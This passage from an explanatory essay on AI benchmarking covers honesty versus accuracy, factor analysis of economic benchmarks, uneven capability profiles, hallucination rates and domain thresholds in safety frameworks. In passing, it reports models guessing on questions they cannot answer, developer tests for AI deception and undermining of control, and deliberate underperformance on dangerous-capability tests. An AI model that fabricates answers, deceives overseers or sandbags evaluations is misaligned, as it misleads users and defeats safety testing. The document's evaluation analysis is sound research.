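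*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguished honesty, which means saying what one believes, from accuracy, which means believing what is true. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Desai and colleagues found, as did Ai2's BenchMIRT analysis, that BBQ's accuracy score correlates more closely with reasoning than with other tests of bias. They found clearer evidence of a separate trait in refusal tests, where models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The two kinds of test may just record opposite ends of one scale of caution, but that scale is different from general capability.

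The relationship between safety and capability is less settled for AI agents, which act through software as well as answering questions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models can misbehave more or be easier to manipulate. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the link between safety and knowledge scores depended on how the safety score was calculated, even within one benchmark. Two of its safety measures had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

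### Do economic benchmarks measure something of their own?

Companies that buy AI systems pay particular attention to benchmarks that imitate paid work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether these benchmarks measure anything that a general score misses. He used a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, which listed 548 *configurations*, each a model at one setting for reasoning or effort. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks he studied, four of which imitate paid work. He wrote down his hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

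The twelve benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first held 74.5% of the *common variance*, the variance that the factors explain together. That share probably understates the first factor's dominance. His second factor explained as much variance as 2.34 tests, but the second principal component of the same table explained only as much as 0.91 tests. Extracting the first factor so that it explained as much of the common variance as possible would raise its share to at least 83%. Zhu's alternative analyses, which used ranks or kept one row per model, gave shares above 90%.

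Release date accounted for about half of the variance in the first factor. To see what remained without it, Zhu made a *date adjustment*, much as Kearns had adjusted for model size. Suppose scores on a benchmark rise by 20 points a year. We would expect a model released six months later than average to score 10 points above average, so if it scores 14 points above, its adjusted score is +4.

After the adjustment, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point fall that Zhu had required in advance. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the data are compatible with no fall. The adjustment also removes real progress, as it did in Krakauer's analysis.

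Zhu then asked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. He used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep, and it kept only one both before and after the date adjustment, so he found no separate economic factor. When he extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks did load together. But a hard programming benchmark (0.82) and a test of factual knowledge (0.69), neither of which he had classed as economic, loaded on the same factor, so "economic" may be the wrong name for it even if it is real.

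In his last test, he hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using their mean and then using three factors. He estimated the factors from four fifths of the configurations and made predictions for the remaining fifth, so the hidden scores could not influence the factors. Using the factors instead of the mean reduced the typical error from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations and raised the variance explained from 77% to 81%.

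| Economic benchmark | What the model has to do | Fall in squared error with three factors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Produce professional work that judges prefer | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Complete tasks by typing commands | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| τ³-Banking | Carry out banking requests in several steps | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
| τ²-Bench | Help a simulated customer with software tools | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |
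| All four | | 0.037 | 0.019 to 0.055 |

These results come from ridge regression, which predicts a score from a weighted sum. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort configurations into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions and predict each group's average. With these methods, the three factors did worse than the mean, raising the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods were less accurate to begin with, and 96 rows are few for forming reliable groups, so the ridge regression results are more credible. But Zhu had not chosen a prediction method in advance, which makes the positive result less secure.

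### How both verdicts can be right

Parallel analysis found no economic factor, but several factors predicted economic scores better than one average did. The two results are compatible because a pattern can be too small to count as a factor and still improve predictions.

The four invented tests of vocabulary and shapes show this. Parallel analysis usually keeps one factor for them, even though they form two groups. Predicting one vocabulary test from the mean of the other three tests explains 53% of its variance, and keeping the vocabulary and shape scores separate raises this to 81%.

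In Zhu's data, a second factor had to explain more than 1.57 times the variance of a single test to pass parallel analysis. If a shared economic ability explained 15% of the variance on each of the four economic benchmarks, its total would be only 0.6 times the variance of a single test. Parallel analysis would miss this ability, but it could still improve a forecast.

That does not mean such an ability exists. The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so what the mean leaves out is not specifically economic. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu kept the other three among the predictors. Hiding all four at once would be a stricter test of whether the remaining benchmarks already contain the same information.

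The three-factor forecast may beat a plain mean without there being a second ability. The mean counts every benchmark equally, whereas the forecast learns how much weight to give each factor. Even if there were only one ability, a forecast that relied less on the noisier benchmarks would beat the mean. The first factor alone should have been a fair comparison, but its error was 0.950, hardly better than guessing the average every time. A factor that dominates the scores should not predict so badly, and Zhu acknowledges that the data determine its direction only weakly. A single index with well-chosen weights would be a better comparison for the three factors.

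### Testing a new benchmark in two steps

Zhu turns his method into a procedure that anyone with a table of scores and release dates can follow:

1. Adjust every benchmark for release date, run a factor analysis and see whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
2. Hide the new benchmark, predict its scores from the others, and see whether several factors predict it better than the mean does, with an interval that excludes zero.

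In his reading, a benchmark that passes both steps measures something distinct. One that passes only the second shares something with the other benchmarks beyond the general score, but has no factor of its own. One that fails both is just another measure of general progress.

Suppose an insurer builds ClaimsBench, in which a model reads a claim file and decides how much to pay. The insurer tests 100 models that already have scores on twelve other benchmarks. After the date adjustment, parallel analysis keeps one factor. ClaimsBench loads on it at 0.8 and so fails the first step. In the second step, the typical error is 0.50 with the mean and 0.45 with three factors. The squared error therefore falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, and if the interval excludes zero, ClaimsBench passes the second step. The insurer would then have a reason to publish the score separately, but not to say that it has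 found a distinct ability to handle claims.

A single new benchmark can almost never pass the first step, because a factor needs several tests that share it. The insurer could follow Campbell and Fiske and add two more tests of claims handling in different formats, such as an interview with a simulated customer and a search for errors in past decisions. If scores on all three correlated more strongly with one another than with scores on the other benchmarks, the case for a distinct ability would be much stronger.

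Failing both steps is also harder to interpret than Zhu suggests. Suppose the error for ClaimsBench were 0.95 with either method. The other benchmarks would then explain only about 10% of its variance, so it could hardly be another measure of general progress. It would be measuring either something new or mostly noise. The insurer could check which by splitting the questions into two halves and correlating the scores. A correlation of 0.9 would show that the scores weren't mostly noise. Zhu accepts that his second step works only if the existing benchmarks include something related to the new one.

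### What only real work can show

A benchmark could pass both steps and still not measure what its name suggests. The three claims tests could form a factor because they all use long documents, or because one developer trained its models on insurance files. Both steps compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so they can't show whether models with high scores do good work. Checking that requires an *outside criterion*, a measure of success that does not come from a benchmark.

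Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, built benchmarks for individual occupations and compared them with GDPval's scores for the same occupations. The average correlation was 0.67, and in most comparisons the new benchmarks did at least as well as general ones. This is useful convergent evidence, but GDPval is itself a benchmark, so the comparison only checks one test against another.

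For ClaimsBench, the insurer could let each model handle real claims under supervision and record how often experienced staff had to correct it. Even if ClaimsBench scores correlated highly with correct decisions, a general score might predict those decisions equally well, so the insurer also needs to check whether adding ClaimsBench to the general score improves the prediction.

Suppose the mean of the other benchmarks correlates with correct decisions at 0.6, ClaimsBench correlates with them at 0.7, and the two scores correlate with each other at 0.8. The mean alone explains 36% of the variance in correct decisions, and the two together explain 49%. ClaimsBench would then be worth running, even if it had no factor of its own.

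Such a trial would need many models to give a clear answer. With only ten, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.7 would run from about 0.13 to 0.92.

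## Uneven profiles and the decisions that depend on them

A capability profile is *uneven* (many writers say "jagged") when a system is much stronger in some domains than in others. An insurer choosing a model to handle claims cares about a few abilities, and so does a safety team deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon. An average score is a good guide for either of them only if the model is about equally strong in every domain.

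Comparing a model's scores across domains requires a unit that means the same thing in each one, and percentages don't provide that. Suppose other models average 92% on an easy test, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 15% on a hard test, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model that scores 90% on the easy test and 30% on the hard one is one standard deviation below average on the first and three above average on the second, so it is stronger on the hard test relative to other models, despite its lower percentage there.

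For example, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64% on one programming benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 51% on another, FrontierCode, in October 2026. It ranked second on both, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so the 13-point gap is not evidence of a weakness.

Ranks did reveal a weakness elsewhere. Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index with 59 points and came first on four of the nine benchmarks, but its rating for producing business documents was 1,609, behind at least three other models. One of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was rated 1,678 despite scoring only 46 on the whole index. If the ratings work like chess ratings, Kimi's documents would win about 60% of direct comparisons with Carbon's. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software show a similar contrast. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, as Lee reports, but trailed Claude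 Fable 5.1 in software.

A model's rank doesn't show how far it is from the models above and below it, and the rank can fall because a competitor released a better model. Comparing each score with a fixed sample of people, as the DeepMind team proposes, avoids the second problem. Neither method removes measurement error. If a system were equally good at ten things, its best and worst scores would still typically be about three standard errors apart.

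### Second overall, and a frequent guesser

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached second place on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also reports that, at maximum effort, Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. In October the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

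The different effort settings make the comparison rough, but the largest gaps are too large to be due to chance. The test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If a model misses 1,000 of them, the margin of error on its guessing rate is about three percentage points.

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the *hallucination rate*, which is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of the whole test. The firm's combined score for the test matches the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which implies that Opus answered about 65% of the questions correctly. The last two columns below show how the models compare if each wrong answer cancels one right answer, and if it cancels ten.

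| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong answers cancel one | Wrong answers cancel ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | −108 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 27 |

Each model is the best choice for some users, depending on how much harm a wrong answer does. Opus is best for a quiz writer who checks every answer, because it gets the most right. Carbon is best if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, as a wrong dose of medicine might, Argon is best, even though it declines half the questions.

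The overall index gives only 5% of its weight to not guessing, so a model that guesses every time loses at most five points. In November, Astra led Carbon by about 62 points to 60. Doubling the weight on not guessing to 10%, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, would bring both models to about 61, assuming Carbon's guessing rate had not changed since October.

A model's total can rise while something its users care about gets worse. Astra's index score rose by five points between versions 6 and 6.2, but its guessing rate also rose, from 50% to 59%. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points overall but lost three on the firm's separate index for programming agents, mainly because it left out key facts more often in one of the tests. A software company that upgraded because of the higher total could have ended up with a model that was worse at programming.

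Guessing is at least partly separate from knowledge. In September, on an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. Developers can evidently change this rate a lot from one model to the next, so users can't assume a new model will behave like the old one. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November 19 Google had replaced Argon in its Gemini app with Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked third on the index.

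### Task length as a common unit

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, a unit that could apply in almost any domain. The usual figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter and more useful to someone who won't be checking the work.

If a model had a horizon of two hours in programming and five minutes in operating a web browser, its unevenness would be easy to understand. METR's main measurements, however, come from software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the approach to other kinds of task, including driving a car and operating a computer, using a method that needs less detailed data. It warns that many of these data are less robust than those for software.

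Multiplying human time by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, but estimated this relationship from the data instead of assuming it. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

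Equal ratios between domains can therefore mean different things. A model with a horizon of 3 minutes in one field and 30 minutes in another might be only slightly weaker in the first, whereas a gap between 30 minutes and 5 hours, also tenfold, would be substantial. Both conclusions assume that the curve for software holds in both fields, and it may not.

The best models have also quickly come close to the ceiling of METR's tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recounts forecasting in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66.

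The upper end of that interval is more than twelve times the lower end. When a model solves nearly every task, there is little evidence about where its success rate would drop to half. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it estimated the human time instead of measuring it. With this much uncertainty, a model could be several times stronger in software than in another field without the difference being clear.

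METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

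Reinforcement learning could explain much of this gap, since it is harder to use when no program can check the answer, as with the choice of a research direction. METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, judging it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. The comparison with Fable 5.1 rests mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic.

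A profile organized by subject would hide this kind of unevenness. AI research includes both writing code for experiments and deciding which experiments are worth running, so one score for "AI research" would average a strength with a weakness. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits Hong's finding that even the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index fell short of its standard for employees.

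### When the average is the right summary

Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of coding steps and 50% of legal steps, while model B succeeds on 70% of each, so both average 70%. The table shows how often each model would complete different jobs if success on each step is independent of the others.

| Job | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One coding step | 90% | 70% |
| One legal step | 50% | 70% |
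| One coding step and one legal step | 45% | 49% |
| Two coding steps and one legal step | 41% | 34% |
| Ten coding steps | 35% | 3% |

A is the better choice for a buyer who needs only code, and its advantage grows with the length of the job. B is slightly better for a job that needs one step of each kind, because A fails the legal step half the time. If the job has a second coding step, A is better. The average is the right summary for a buyer with many separate tasks, half coding and half legal, if each success is equally useful by itself, and that buyer would do equally well with either model.

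Independence is a strong assumption. Clear instructions, for example, might help a model with both steps of the same job. If each model's successes on the two steps coincided as much as possible, A would complete 50% of the jobs and B would complete 70%. If they coincided as little as possible, both would complete 40%. B's advantage would be 20 points in the first case and zero in the second, so measuring it requires a test of whole jobs.

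A buyer who knows the separate scores can also use both models. Sending the coding step to A and the legal step to B raises the chance of finishing the two-step job to 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, well above what either model achieves alone. GitHub's Copilot Fusion similarly divides programming work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, though its main benefit is a lower price. Artificial Analysis found that it scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 on programming at half the cost per task.

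### Why safety frameworks set thresholds by domain

Several developers have published *safety frameworks*, which describe the precautions they will take if a model becomes capable of causing severe harm. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an association of AI developers, describes what its members typically test for:

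- help with making or delivering chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- automating sophisticated cyberattacks
- carrying out AI research and development autonomously

Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

Developers first work out with experts how a particular harm could happen. They then specify an ability that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to create and use a biological weapon. A total score is poorly suited to detecting such an ability. Two models could both average 60 across ten domains, one by scoring 60 in each and the other by scoring 95 in virology and about 56 in the other nine. The second may be far more dangerous, and its mediocre results in law and accounting don't reduce the danger.

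Small changes can also matter a great deal. Lewis points out that for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. The same is true of designing a weapon that could kill millions, yet a rise from 0% to 2% on that task would add only 0.2 percentage points to an average of ten domains.

Weaknesses do reduce the danger when they affect a step that the attack requires, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a *bottleneck*. As with the job that needs both coding and law, failure at one such step can make the whole attempt fail. If experts believe that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, developers can test whether the model helps novices carry out laboratory procedures. If it doesn't, the risk may be acceptable even if the model knows a lot of biology.

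If the model removes every bottleneck that the experts can identify, developers can simulate a large part of the attack by asking novices to carry out a harmless version of its main steps. Some novices use the model and others don't, and the developers compare how often each group succeeds. This is slow and expensive, but it tests the combination of abilities that the attack would need. It also works if the experts were wrong about which step was the bottleneck.

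Domain thresholds also let developers vary precautions by domain. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes how Anthropic released one underlying model under two names in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. A limit based on general capability would have treated the two products alike and restricted ordinary uses, such as drafting a contract, as well as dangerous ones. Developers can also act on one domain during training, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

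Safeguards make profiles harder to interpret, because a model may score badly on biology questions by refusing to answer them. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects refusal or deliberate underperformance before treating it as evidence that the model lacks ability. Someone who tested a model only with its safeguards on might conclude that it knew little biology, although the same parameters would produce much better answers without them.

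### Abilities that nobody listed

Domain-specific thresholds work only for dangers that somebody has thought of. A developer with excellent tests for biology and hacking could still miss a model that had become very good at, say, manipulating financial markets. The Frontier Model Forum also values general benchmarks because they can detect jumps in performance that specialized tests miss. If a new model does far better than the last one on a broad range of tasks, developers have reason to look for new abilities, even if every domain test result is reassuring.

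General scores can also save a lot of testing. Suppose that a general score correlates at 0.8 with a dangerous ability among existing models, that both are normally distributed, and that the threshold for concern is one standard deviation above the average for that ability. The general score then gives the following chances that a model is over the threshold.

| General score | Chance of being over the threshold |
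|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.1% |
| Average | 5% |
| One standard deviation above average | 37% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 84% |

A weak model is very unlikely to be dangerous in this way, so a developer can reasonably test it lightly. For a model one standard deviation above average, the general score isn't enough to tell whether the model is dangerous, and only tests of the dangerous ability itself can show that. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence, in which comparing a new model with one that developers already consider safe is usually enough for models well behind the leaders, while stronger models may need bottleneck tests or simulations.

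The calculation assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones, and two kinds of change would make that assumption false. First, a developer could train a model heavily in one narrow field, which might raise the dangerous ability and barely affect the general score. A model with only average general ability would then have a chance much higher than 5% of exceeding the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests asking experts in the field to look for cases like this.

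Second, a model could gain an ability that the standard benchmarks don't test. A model that can follow live video might guide a novice through laboratory work even if it scores below the leading models on written questions. For such new abilities, the Frontier Model Forum recommends asking experts which bottlenecks the ability could remove and, if they find any, testing the model thoroughly, whatever its general score.
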